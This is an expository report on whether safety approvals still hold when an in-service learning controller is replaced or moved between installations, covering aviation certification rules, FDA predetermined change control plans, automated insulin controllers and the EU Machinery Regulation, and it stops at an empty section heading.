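# Replacing a learning controller in a certified system: what happens to the safety evidence

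## Why replaceable parts depend on identical behaviour

A controller is the hardware and software that reads sensors and commands actuators to steer a physical system. That system, called the plant, may be an airframe, an engine, a robot arm or a patient's glucose level. An installation is one particular plant with its own sensors, actuators and controller, as approved for use. In regulated industries, an authority must approve such a system before anyone may operate it, and it bases that approval on evidence about how the controller and plant behave together.

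Machines outlast their parts, so owners replace the parts that fail. Replacing a part normally does not affect the machine's approval, because all units with the same part number are supposed to behave alike. Controllers that learn in service may not, because two that were identical when they left the factory can respond differently to the same sensor readings a year later. If one then replaces the other, it is unclear whether the original approval still covers the machine.

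### An ordinary replacement

Suppose a flight control computer on an airliner fails overnight. The computer is a line-replaceable unit, a sealed unit designed to be swapped quickly where the machine operates, without workshop repair. A technician replaces it with a spare that has the same part number, then loads the software or checks which version is already installed. The technician runs an installation test, which is the check between fitting the unit and returning the machine to service, and signs the maintenance record so the aircraft can leave in the morning.

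Nobody repeats the analysis and test flying behind the original approval when a unit is replaced. The installation test shows only that the new unit is present, connected, healthy and loaded with the right software. According to *Software configuration management* (2022), from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), software verification typically establishes that the load succeeded and that the proper part number or database is in place. CASA also requires an independent verification for flight control software, but that too is a check on the maintenance work. Nearly all the safety evidence for the new unit therefore comes from other units.

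The law allows this because regulators approve a design, and the approval then covers every unit shown to conform to it. This is called a type approval, and in aviation the document is a type certificate. Under the US statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises production of a "duplicate" of a type-certificated aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance after finding that the duplicate will conform to the certificate. An individual aircraft gets its airworthiness certificate once the FAA finds that it matches the certificated type and an inspection shows that it is safe to fly.

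Under the statute's regulations, in eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, a type design consists of the drawings, specifications, dimensions, materials, processes, and any other data needed to determine "by comparison" the airworthiness of later products of the same type. So an inspector shows that the five-hundredth unit matches a design that has already passed, without having to show afresh that the unit is safe.

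According to the FAA's *Eligibility, Quality, and Identification of Aeronautical Replacement Parts* (2018), the installer must determine that a replacement part is eligible for that product, and must leave the product at least equal to its original or properly altered condition. A matching part number is not enough to establish eligibility. The FAA warns that when a seller without an FAA certificate vouches that a shipment contains the correct part, the assurance means only that the part number matches the purchase order.

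### Form, fit and function

Engineers usually consider two units the same if they match in form, fit and function. *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a US military handbook on configuration management (keeping a product consistent with its documents), defines form as shape, size, mass and other physical parameters, fit as the ability to connect physically with another item, and function as the action an item is designed to perform. An interchangeable item performs equivalently to the one it replaces, and a technician can exchange the two "without selection for fit or performance" and without altering them or neighbouring items, "except for adjustment".

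The demanding part of this definition is "without selection", which means that the technician may take any box off the shelf. If only some boxes with a given part number suited an aircraft, someone would have to choose among them, and they would no longer be interchangeable in the handbook's sense. The handbook's weaker category, the substitute item, covers things that are exchangeable only under specified conditions or in particular applications. The entry for *interchangeability* in FS-1037C (1996), a US federal glossary, has nearly the same wording as the handbook but requires equal durability as well as equal performance.

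A learning controller has some appeal as a spare because it tunes itself to whatever plant it meets, so no one has to select or adjust it. This is a large part of why engineers want such controllers. But self-tuning differs from the adjustment that some specifications allow when a part is replaced. A technician follows a written procedure, ends at a setting that someone can check, and finishes before the machine returns to service. A learning controller adjusts itself afterwards, in operation, and may never finish. Not all specifications allow adjustment, either. *MIL-C-18244A(WEP)*, a US military specification, requires all assemblies with the same manufacturer's part number to be directly and completely interchangeable in installation and performance "without adjustment".

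Units with the same part number have never been identical. They differ within manufacturing tolerances when new, and wear separates them further. Aviation copes with both. The type design fixes the tolerances, and for parts with a limited life the FAA expects historical records that substantiate each serial number's operating time or cycles. Maintenance therefore already takes a part's history into account. That history is manageable because it reduces to one or two figures, which a mechanic can compare with a published limit. No comparable figure exists for what a controller has learned. Ten thousand hours of learning might leave it better matched to its next machine than a new unit, or much less well matched.

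### Software and its part numbers

Software was already a problem for the old scheme, because a technician can change how a box behaves without changing how it looks. *Aircraft Software Configuration Management* (2025), from New Zealand's civil aviation authority (CAA of NZ), acknowledges that new software often leaves the hardware part number unchanged. The regulators responded by treating software as a part in its own right. CASA ties the software part number directly to the code, so any change to the code changes the number or other identifier. CAA of NZ treats a change to a system's software configuration as a design change, unless it is to an aeronautical database.

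Records then show which software is in each unit and which aircraft each unit is in. The operator keeps an authorised configuration, a list of the units and software versions it accepts for each aircraft, and verification means comparing that list with what the aircraft contains. Two aircraft of the same model may need different versions, and whoever loads a spare in advance cannot be sure which aircraft it will go into. The FAA's draft advisory circular *Software Management During Aircraft Maintenance* (2022) therefore does not let a technician assume that a preloaded spare is correctly configured. Where the approved design calls for verification, CASA does not accept a label on the unit as the sole evidence of the software inside.

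This works because such software changes only when a person loads something. A learning controller's parameters change without anyone loading anything, while its code, part number and maintenance record stay the same. A technician could identify the current parameters exactly by computing their checksum, but this would not help much, because no authorised list could contain the checksum of a state that did not exist when the operator drew up the list.

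The rules allow some data to change without new approval. Navigation databases change every 28 days, and operators may edit user-modifiable software within bounds that the approved design sets in advance. Regulators could conceivably approve bounds for learned parameters in the same way, but the precedent is weaker than it looks. CAA of NZ places user-modifiable software at Level E of the software standard DO-178B, the level for functions with no effect on safety, whereas a control law that keeps an aircraft stable belongs at the other end of that scale. CASA also wants user-modifiable software kept away from the core software.

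### How identical units come apart

The trouble comes from controllers that keep learning in service, not from machine learning itself. A frozen controller is produced by machine learning, but its parameters no longer change in service. Every copy has the same fixed list of numbers, so a part number can identify it like any other software. A learning controller keeps changing its parameters in service, and the values it has acquired from its own operating history are its learned state. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. A controller that looks up its settings in a table, for instance by airspeed and temperature, is not learning either, however much its behaviour varies in flight. Engineers filled in the table beforehand, and two units with the same inputs will return the same settings.

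A toy example shows how learning can make two initially identical units behave differently. Let the plant's response be *y* = *bu*, where *u* is the controller's command and *b* is the actuator's strength. The target response is always 1. The controller stores one parameter, θ, and sends *u* = θ. After each command it measures the response, computes the error *e* = 1 − *y*, and replaces θ with θ + 0.5*e*. Every unit leaves the factory with the same code and with θ = 1.

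One unit is fitted to machine A, whose actuator works as designed (*b* = 1). The first response is 1, so the error is zero and θ stays at 1. Another unit is fitted to machine B, whose worn actuator delivers 80% of the intended effect (*b* = 0.8). The first response is 0.8, so θ rises to 1.1. The next response is 0.88, and θ rises to 1.16, then to 1.196, and eventually settles at 1.25, where the response is 1. Both machines now respond as intended. The two controllers have the same part number and code, but machine B's sends commands 25% stronger than machine A's.

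If B's controller is moved to machine A, its first response is 1.25, which is 25% too strong. The error halves with each further command, so the controller soon recovers, but the machine is in service while this happens. Whether a 25% excess on the first command matters depends on the machine. A factory-fresh unit on machine B would at first respond 20% too weakly. On a machine of another type with *b* = 5, the controller would not recover, because the same learning rule would make the error 50% larger at every step, with alternating sign, until something broke or a limit stopped the growth.

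The problem is worse in real controllers, which store many parameters. Suppose a controller keeps a separate θ for each airspeed band and updates only the one for the band it is flying in. Two units on equally worn aircraft will then differ if one aircraft has flown mostly short, slow trips, and the difference will stay hidden until someone flies that aircraft fast. A short ground test would exercise few of the bands. In the FAA-sponsored study *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) remark that an adaptive system's performance is predictable only if its learning history is known, and a part number does not record that history.

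### Four replacement cases

How much a technician knows when fitting a controller depends on whether it is frozen, which type of plant it comes from, and what is in its memory. There are four distinct cases.

1. A frozen controller fitted to another installation of the type it was trained for. The parameters are known and are the ones that the manufacturer tested. What is unknown is whether this particular plant, with its wear, repairs and sensor errors, lies within the range of plants that the training and testing covered. This is close to the ordinary replacement, and the same question arises for controllers that engineers design by hand.

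2. A frozen controller fitted to a different type. The parameters are just as well known, but the evidence about them concerns another plant. How the new plant will respond to this controller's commands is unknown, even when the connectors match and the unit passes its own self-test. Fit is there and function is in doubt. In the handbook's terms the unit is at best a substitute item, and someone has to establish the conditions under which it may substitute.

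3. A learning controller fitted with its learned state blank. The starting parameters and the learning rule are known and are the same in every new unit. What the controller will learn is unknown, and so are the time it will take and its behaviour in the meantime. The machine's age matters here. The original controller may have started on a new machine and followed its wear gradually, whereas the replacement meets all the wear at once, as the fresh unit did on machine B.

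4. A learning controller fitted with a state learned elsewhere. Here even the starting behaviour is unknown, unless someone has kept the state and a record of the plant that produced it. What the controller will go on to learn from that starting point is unknown too.

A replacement unit can contain a state learned elsewhere without anyone having decided to transfer it. For example, a workshop may repair a unit's power supply, leave its memory unchanged and return it to stores as a spare. The FAA is already concerned about retired units that still contain private keys and personal data when they re-enter an operator's stock or go on sale. A learned state could be passed on in the same way, and a receiving inspector who checked only part numbers would not notice it.

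Another option is to copy the learned state from the failed unit into the spare, so that the spare starts with parameters learned on the plant it will control. This works only if the failed unit is still readable and the fault did not corrupt what it learned. If a sensor drifted for a month before anyone noticed, the controller would have spent that month learning from wrong readings. Copying also preserves behaviour that, in most schemes, no one ever approved.

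### Three questions

When a learning controller is replaced with one from outside the installation, the owner or regulator first needs to know whether the original approval still applies. It might continue, because the design includes the learning rule and has not changed. It might lapse until someone produces part of the evidence again. Or it might only ever have covered the controller's behaviour at delivery, in which case the replacement exposes a gap that has existed since the first day of service.

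The replacement also has to be validated. An installation test can confirm a connection or a version number in minutes. It is much less clear what test, and how long a test, would show that a learned state suits this plant or that a blank controller will learn safely on it.

The last question is whether anyone can certify the behaviour of one identified unit rather than the design it was built to. Such per-unit certification would attach the approval to a serial number and a learned state. The certifier would have to state how long the approval lasts while the unit keeps learning, and could use only evidence about that unit, which is far scarcer than evidence about a fleet.

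The problem has no settled name, and very little has been written about it directly. Writers on replacement parts mostly assume that a part's behaviour is fixed, and writers on learning controllers mostly assume that the controller stays in the system where it learned. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect and comes from rules for other kinds of change, mathematical results on adaptive control, fleet statistics, experiments that move learned controllers between robots, and accidents in which a replacement unit or reused program did not match the machine.

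## What aviation rules require when a control unit is replaced

Before a control unit flies on a particular aircraft, regulators approve its design, its production and the aircraft itself. If the unit is a spare, an installer must also judge it eligible for that aircraft. Each decision depends on a comparison with an approved design. A learning controller can pass every comparison and still behave differently from the unit it replaces, because the design does not include what the controller learns later.

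### Comparing a unit with its design

For a learning controller, the type design approved under the type certificate could include the code, the starting parameters and the learning rule, but not the parameters a unit will have after a year in service, because those depend on the aircraft it flies in. Production approval has the same limit. A manufacturer shows that each new unit duplicates the approved design, but learning controllers that are identical when they leave the factory diverge in service, after production inspection has ended.

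The airworthiness certificate of an individual aircraft comes closer to what a learning controller would need. It depends partly on a finding that the particular aircraft is safe to fly, which a regulator might extend to the controller's learned state. But the FAA makes this finding with the original controller installed, and fitting a spare years later does not require a new one.

The installer must leave the aircraft in a condition at least equal to its original or properly altered condition, a requirement that is hard to interpret when the controller learns. On machine B in the earlier toy example, the failed controller had learned to compensate for a worn actuator. A new replacement is equal to the original controller as first delivered, but with it the machine at first responds 20% too weakly. Because the installer's duty covers the whole aircraft, fitting the new unit seems to breach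 that duty, at least until the unit has learned to compensate.

Some equipment also has its own approval under a Technical Standard Order (TSO), an FAA minimum performance standard for one kind of equipment. The installer must still determine that the equipment is eligible for the specific aircraft.

All of this assumes that the approved design already contains a controller of the same kind. According to the FAA, an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again before it can incorporate AI. A technician therefore cannot treat a flight control computer produced by machine learning as a spare part for a conventional one, even if the connectors match. The aircraft's designer must first show that the new equipment does its intended job and that the design keeps the risk from any failure acceptably low. The FAA wrote these requirements in terms of performance, without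 prescribing a technology, and expects them to be adequate for frozen controllers.

### Taking evidence to another installation

Manufacturers would like to prove a component once and use it in many aircraft. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a machine-learning product that has gone some way towards this. The avionics company Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a function that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a computationally intensive algorithm. The company chose this function because a failure would have little effect on safety. It is at Level D on the scale of design assurance levels, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

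Collins described to the FAA the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results. The two then agreed on a method for showing compliance that applies to several TSOs. They recorded it in an issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle a novel certification question on a particular project.

Collins can reuse the agreed method for producing evidence, but anyone putting a different network into a different article would still have to produce new evidence. The network also only advises a pilot, who can ignore it, and it does not command any actuator. The case is therefore a weak precedent for moving a controller between aircraft, though it is a useful one for approving a frozen model.

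The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more guidance on moving a model, in concept papers for applicants to use until formal rules exist. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under this guidance, the hardware and software that run a model must stay consistent with the environment the applicant validated. Any change needs an impact analysis to identify which assurance work must be redone, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

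EASA is concerned here with the computer that runs the model, not the airframe or engine that the model controls. But if moving identical parameters to another processor means re-examining some of the evidence, it seems reasonable that moving them to a different type of airframe or engine should mean re-examining more of it, because much of the evidence concerned how the old one responded.

The required assurance level can change too. Engineers assign it according to what a failure would do in a particular aircraft and operation. A controller developed to Level C, where the worst failure is classed as major, might control something far more critical in another aircraft. Its evidence would then be insufficient even if it passed every test. The installer has to redo the safety assessment for the new aircraft type and show that the controller meets the resulting level.

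### Assuring the learning itself

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA treats frozen and learning controllers as separate problems. A frozen controller goes through safety assurance before it enters service, and the FAA accepts it as part of the system design. The manufacturer may use data collected in service to train an improved version, but each new version needs assurance before release. This limits how often the manufacturer can update the controller. In-service monitoring falls under the aircraft's continued operational safety programme, which deals with problems that emerge after certification.

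That approach cannot work for a controller that changes its own parameters, because every update would be a new version. The FAA accepts that qualifying each one is impossible and concludes that the assurance strategy "will need to address the learning itself". Assurance would have to happen in operation or be part of the learning process. The FAA notes that a system might weaken its original safety case by learning something inaccurate, or something true only in unusual conditions. It suggests that new regulations may be needed, for example to require active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

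The toy controller shows how assuring the learning could make units interchangeable within a fleet. Suppose that every aircraft has an actuator strength *b* between 0.8 and 1, and that a first response within 25% of the target is tolerable. Suppose also that the software keeps the learned parameter θ between 0.94 and 1.25. A technician could then move any unit to any aircraft in the fleet. The worst mismatches are θ = 1.25 on an unworn actuator, which responds 25% too strongly, and θ = 0.94 on the most worn one, which responds about 25% too weakly. In both cases the error shrinks with each command. The controller can still learn the ideal θ for each aircraft, because it always lies between 1 and 1.25.

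A regulator could approve this controller once, and the approval would cover replacements without anyone reading the learned state. But this would require a reliable range for *b*, an agreed tolerance for the first response, and a proof that covers every permitted starting value. The proof takes a few lines for one parameter, but with thousands of parameters, separate limits on each would not be enough, because individually acceptable values could still be harmful in combination.

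The FAA mentions recurrent certification but does not specify an interval or what the examiner would examine. If the examiner assessed one unit's learned state on one aircraft, it is unclear whether the result would still apply after the unit moved to another. A unit with a current certificate could then be eligible only for the aircraft it came from. If the certificate covered the learning rule instead, replacement would be easier, but the examiner would have learned little about any particular unit.

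The FAA also lists run-time assurance among its research topics. In this approach, a simpler, separately verified monitor switches to a fallback when the main controller crosses set limits. This could help with replacements because the monitor does not learn, so every unit with the same part number would have the same monitor. The monitor's limits would still have to suit the aircraft. The FAA also asks why anyone would keep the fallback in reserve, instead of using it all the time, if it can guarantee safe performance. For a learning controller, the likely answer is that the fallback performs worse. The owner would then have to decide how much poor performance is acceptable while a new unit learns.

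None of this is close to becoming a procedure. The FAA has known about the difficulty for a decade, having sponsored the 2016 study of adaptive systems by Wilkinson and colleagues, but its roadmap gives learning systems a lower priority than frozen ones. In July 2024 the agency expected work on learning systems to stay at the "discovery" stage for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027. For frozen systems in highly critical functions, it thought harmonised methods might be possible in three to five years. It planned draft policy documents on AI in certification for late 2024 and position papers on specific uses for early 2026, but set no date for the advisory circulars that would turn settled policy into general guidance.

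### The European proposal and the joint standard

EASA has worked in the opposite order, writing general guidance first and applying it to products afterwards. Until formal rules exist, it handles early applications through special conditions, such as *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* (2022), which add requirements where the ordinary certification specifications are inadequate. It published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The NPA sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act.

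The NPA is still a proposal. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that consultation had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. It was planned for 2026, according to Bailey (2025) in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, but had not appeared when Ryan wrote. Rules for replacing AI-based parts would fit better there than in the first proposal, which sets only general standards.

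The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. It excludes online learning systems and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-regulation site. "Online learning" means learning in operation, so the exclusion would cover every learning controller. The article is a secondary account of a draft and may have simplified it, but it agrees with EASA's earlier position. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA said it would initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none in components at Levels A or B.

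The industry standard is more explicit. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, an American engineering body, are preparing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. Their working group presented the seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only "non-adaptive" machine learning at Level C or below, so developers cannot use it for functions that a safety assessment puts at Level A or B. The group says the restriction to offline learning "limits risk by preventing online learning".

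This standard is also unfinished. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the group at that time planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Both organisations intend to address reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and reward. EASA (2026) added the technique to the proposed third issue of its concept paper in June, and EUROCAE plans an analysis by June 2027 of what ED-324 lacks for it. Engineers can train a controller this way in a simulator and then freeze it, so guidance on the technique could admit many more frozen controllers without admitting any that continue to learn in service.

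### Configuration control of learned parameters

The European documents deal with learned parameters through configuration control, which ensures that a product matches its approved documentation. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA wants the model in service to be static and under configuration control. EASA also wants developers to document how they produced each version, from the raw data through the training runs to the delivered model. In their joint standard, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or neither.

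A technician can verify the fixed parameters of a frozen controller in the same way as any other software load. This check does not work for a learning controller, because the rules have no category for a model that was correct when delivered and has changed since.

Treating learned states as new versions might bring them into the same system, but it would require a great deal of documentation. EASA says a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". For a learning controller, these include the sensor readings from every flight on which it learned and the condition of the aircraft at the time. An operator would have to keep records of both for as long as the unit remained in service, and pass them on with the unit when it moved.

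The FAA has a different objection to the joint standard, one that bears on whether anyone could certify a single unit. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating the model they deploy. The FAA wants measurements of the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and the statistical confidence in its output, as well as evidence that the data covers the whole range of valid inputs.

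This kind of evidence suits per-unit certification better than evidence about development does. An examiner could copy the learned state from a unit, freeze the copy and measure it in a simulator, without knowing how that state came about. The requirement for complete data would be the hardest to meet, because a unit that has flown mostly short, slow trips has learned little about fast flight, however many hours it has logged. The measurements would also apply only to the learned state on the day it was copied, and only to the plant that the simulator represents.

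### The four replacements under these rules

The rules work best for a frozen controller installed in another aircraft of the type it was trained for. The new unit has the approved parameters, so a technician can verify its identity and fit it as an ordinary spare. The FAA expects the developer to have considered the full range of operating conditions over the product's life, and the continued operational safety programme deals with departures from that range. Wear in the aircraft presumably counts as one of these conditions. The FAA does not ask the installer to check whether the aircraft is within the range, and this may be hard to tell from a maintenance record. The rules are more restrictive about what such a controller may do, since neither EASA's initial policy nor the joint standard covers Levels A and B, which include the most critical flight control functions.

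If the frozen controller comes from a different aircraft type, the installer cannot treat it as a spare. The original approval covered the controller in another design, so installing it changes the aircraft's design and needs approval as a design change. None of the documents sets out which evidence may carry over between two types of plant. By analogy with EASA's rule on changing the computer, an applicant would analyse the effects of the change and redo whatever depended on the old plant. The applicant might be able to reuse evidence that the software faithfully reproduces the trained parameters if the computer is the same, but evidence about stability or the aircraft's response to commands would have to come from the new type.

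The European drafts offer no route to approval for a learning controller whose learned state is blank, because they exclude controllers that learn in service. In the United States, a manufacturer could still propose a route through an issue paper, but Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the first approvals to go to models that do not change after deployment. On the day it is installed, a blank unit satisfies configuration control as well as a frozen unit does, because its parameters match those on file, but it stops doing so at its first update.

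A manufacturer might try to avoid this by letting the blank controller learn for a few flights on its new aircraft and then freezing it. The rules would then treat it as a new version of a frozen controller, and the FAA wants assurance for every new version. A fleet of 200 aircraft would need 200 assessments, plus another whenever someone replaced a unit. This would in effect be per-unit certification, and few operators would accept the cost unless most of the assessment could be automated. The early flights would also take place before anyone had assessed the final parameters.

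The same drafts do not cover a learning controller that arrives with a state learned on another aircraft, and the usual inspection of part numbers and records would not reveal that state. The developer cannot trace the parameters to a known training set unless someone kept the previous aircraft's data. The simplest precaution would be to require workshops to restore the starting parameters before returning a unit to stores. No current document contains such a rule, probably because none was written for units that learn in service. Resetting would remove the unknown state, but performance would drop temporarily when the unit was installed in a worn aircraft.

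Civil aviation regulators have not settled how a learning controller would get its first approval, so the question of whether that approval survives a replacement hardly arises yet. When they settle this, they could also cover replacement by requiring applicants to show that the learning is safe from any state a spare might contain, on any aircraft it might be fitted to. If they approve only the delivered unit and its first aircraft, each later replacement will need its own safety argument.

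Learning systems are currently excluded mostly because methods for certifying them are missing. The FAA wants more research before it begins focused work on these systems, and SAE International and EUROCAE describe their limits as a guard against the uncertainties of a novel technology. None of the three bases its position on tests in which a transferred learning controller behaved dangerously. A well-designed learning controller might be safer on a worn aircraft than the frozen unit that the rules allow, because it could adapt to the wear.

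An eligible replacement can still be unsafe. The sensor that technicians fitted to a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX shortly before the aircraft crashed in 2018 had the right part number but was miscalibrated. A frozen controller could have no fault and still be wrong for an aircraft whose actuators had worn beyond anything in the training data. Its part number and checksum would be correct, so the technician would have no reason to reject it.

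## What the rules for medical devices, machinery, vehicles and process plants require

Aviation authorities have largely postponed the question of controllers that learn in service, but some other regulators have not. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can get approval for a change before making it. European machinery law has a category for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" and lets an outside examiner certify a single unit. But most of these rules concern changes to a product, and they barely cover a unit that changes on one machine and then moves to another.

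### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

A company that sells a medical device in the United States normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that improves its device's software by retraining it could therefore have to file many submissions. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new submission.

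The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It includes acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer must fix in advance.
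- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

This guidance is not binding. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) has the same three parts. It is a reissue, which the law firm Knobbe Martens dates to 18 August.

After retraining, the manufacturer compares the new version with both the original and the most recent one. If the new version misses a criterion and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not implement the change. Improvements can fall outside the plan too. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, a company retrains software that detects when an intensive-care patient is becoming unstable, under a plan to reduce false alarms. The new model can also predict instability before it begins. The company cannot add prediction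 to the device's stated uses without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

The plan can also cover "continuous learning", in which software makes the changes automatically in service, although the FDA promises only to consider such plans. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the automatic updates can do, like the limits on θ in the earlier toy example. The FAA has no comparable procedure for aircraft.

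### Changes that differ between units

The manufacturer should also state whether each change will be the same on every device or will vary by site or patient. If a change is the same everywhere, a replacement device needs only the current version of the software. If it varies, two devices of the same model can behave differently and both be within their approval, so the FDA wants the manufacturer to explain which local conditions justify a difference. The FDA also wants to know how often any change will happen, for example once a year or continuously.

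Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a clinician then enters. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software for a particular group of patients at different sites. The manufacturer checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and installs the new version only at sites where it is suitable. If the manufacturer had to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol to judge the results, it would need a new submission, even though the plan covered the change itself.

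If the computer running this software fails, the hospital might borrow one from another hospital. The borrowed computer would have the same product name but run a version adapted to different patients. The FDA does not discuss this case. On a cautious reading, the plan authorises a local version only where local conditions justify it, so the borrowed version is outside the plan unless the manufacturer included such transfers.

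The FDA also suggests that labelling include information about site-specific changes, and that manufacturers consider whether they need a way to return devices to an earlier version. With both in place, the hospital could identify the borrowed version, restore the original and load the version for its own site. This works when the manufacturer has tested and stored each local version. If the software adapts continuously, the only copy of the local version may have been in the computer that failed.

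Suppose a plan lets the toy controller's θ vary within the earlier limits to suit the local actuator. If machine B's controller were moved to machine A, θ would still be within those limits, but its value was justified under the plan by the wear on B's actuator, and A's actuator is not worn. The manufacturer would therefore have to test for such moves as well as for learning from the factory value. The FDA's recommendations would allow a manufacturer to propose tests for moves, but do not specifically call for them.

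### Insulin controllers, pumps and sensors

An automated insulin system has a sensor that measures glucose, a controller that calculates the dose and a pump that delivers it. The FDA has a class for each, so different companies can get their components approved separately and users can combine them. The FDA created the controller class in December 2019, acting on a request from Tandem Diabetes Care for its Control-IQ technology. The rules for controllers are in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), at 21 CFR 862.1356. The rules for pumps are in *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022), at 21 CFR 880.5730, and those for sensors are in *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), at 21 CFR 862.1355.

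The controller must meet special controls, which are requirements specific to its class. Its manufacturer must specify how well a connected sensor and pump have to perform, and have a strategy for ensuring they do. Unless the FDA accepts an alternative, the controller may take readings only from a sensor cleared in the sensor class and send commands only to a pump cleared in the pump class. The label must list the compatible devices and the configurations they work in.

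Other special controls deal with problems that arise because the components come from different companies. The controller and the connected devices must authenticate each other and share information such as battery level and how much drug is left. The controller must remain safe if it loses communication or receives data outside the specified bounds. It must also log commands, alarms, malfunctions and connections. The manufacturers need a plan for who will handle complaints and investigate adverse events.

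Of the regimes covered here, this one comes closest to approving a controller that can be brought into an installation from outside. In terms of the toy example, the pump specification limits the part of *b* that depends on equipment. But the patient is also part of the plant, and the same dose of insulin lowers glucose more in some people than in others. The FDA requires clinical data that represent the intended users, rather than a specification for the patient, so most of the evidence that a controller will suit a particular patient comes from other patients. It also requires separate data for each type of insulin unless the manufacturer can justify leaving them out.

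The special controls do not mention parameters that a controller has learned from its user, and the required record need not include them. If several patients will use the same hardware, the label must explain how to reprocess it safely between uses, which usually means cleaning and disinfecting it. The controls do not explicitly require erasing what the controller learned from the previous patient. The FDA may still have reviewed the learning as part of the design, since the manufacturer must show that the whole device works. But if every participant in the trial started with a new controller, the trial would provide little evidence about one that still has another person's settings.

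The controller can be software rather than a separate device. The FDA describes a Medtronic controller that responds to predicted low glucose as software that controls a compatible pump. According to the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), this controller has no user interface of its own, and users manage it through the pump or a phone app. If controller software runs on the pump, replacing a broken pump also replaces the controller, and any learned state in the old pump's memory is lost with the old pump.

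### Machinery that changes its own behaviour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines such as industrial robots and presses. One of its highest-risk categories is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function.

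A safety component is a part, possibly software, that is sold separately and protects people, but that the machine can work without. A device that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when they come close would qualify. The controller that moves the arm usually would not, because the arm cannot work without it. A parallel category covers self-evolving systems that ensure safety functions and are built into a machine rather than sold separately.

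Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, but for products in these two categories they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The European Union lets manufacturers choose from three procedures. The notified body can examine the type, after which the manufacturer ensures that each unit conforms to it. It can instead approve and audit the manufacturer's quality system, or verify an individual unit.

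For a type examination, the manufacturer submits a specimen that represents planned production. A new specimen of a learning controller would not represent units already in service. In a similar case, where a manufacturer adapts each item in a series to an individual user, the regulation requires specimens that represent the range of users. The same approach might work for learning controllers, with the notified body examining one unit that had learned on a new machine and others that had learned on badly worn ones. A type certificate lasts at most five years before renewal, and the manufacturer must report any change to the approved type that may affect its conformity.

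Unit verification is an existing legal procedure for certifying individual products. The notified body tests the product, issues a certificate and has its identification number put on the product. If no standard prescribes suitable tests, the notified body chooses them. The tests could in principle cover a controller's learned state. But the procedure sets no expiry date for the certificate and doesn't require the tests to be repeated after further learning, so the unit could soon behave differently from when it was tested.

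Other requirements limit what the unit can go on to learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could be hazardous, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and must always be correctable. The European Union also requires such machines to record data about safety-related decisions made by software and keep it for a year.

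These limits do not ensure safety when a controller moves to another machine, because whether a setting is hazardous depends on the machine. If the manufacturer assessed only learning that begins and continues on one machine, the risk assessment would not cover the move. Users must also be able to test the safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer must supply test procedures where appropriate. These tests might help the installer find the problem. For a learning component, they could include checking its response on the new machine.

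"Self-evolving" may not mean only controllers that learn in service. Cristal Standards (2025), in a company article, argues that it also covers models that have stopped learning, because they evolved during training and behave unpredictably in operation. On that reading, a frozen safety component would also need a notified body. The regulation's wording somewhat supports the narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable hazards from the "intended evolution" of the product's behaviour after sale, and a frozen model does not evolve after sale.

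### Spare parts and substantial modifications

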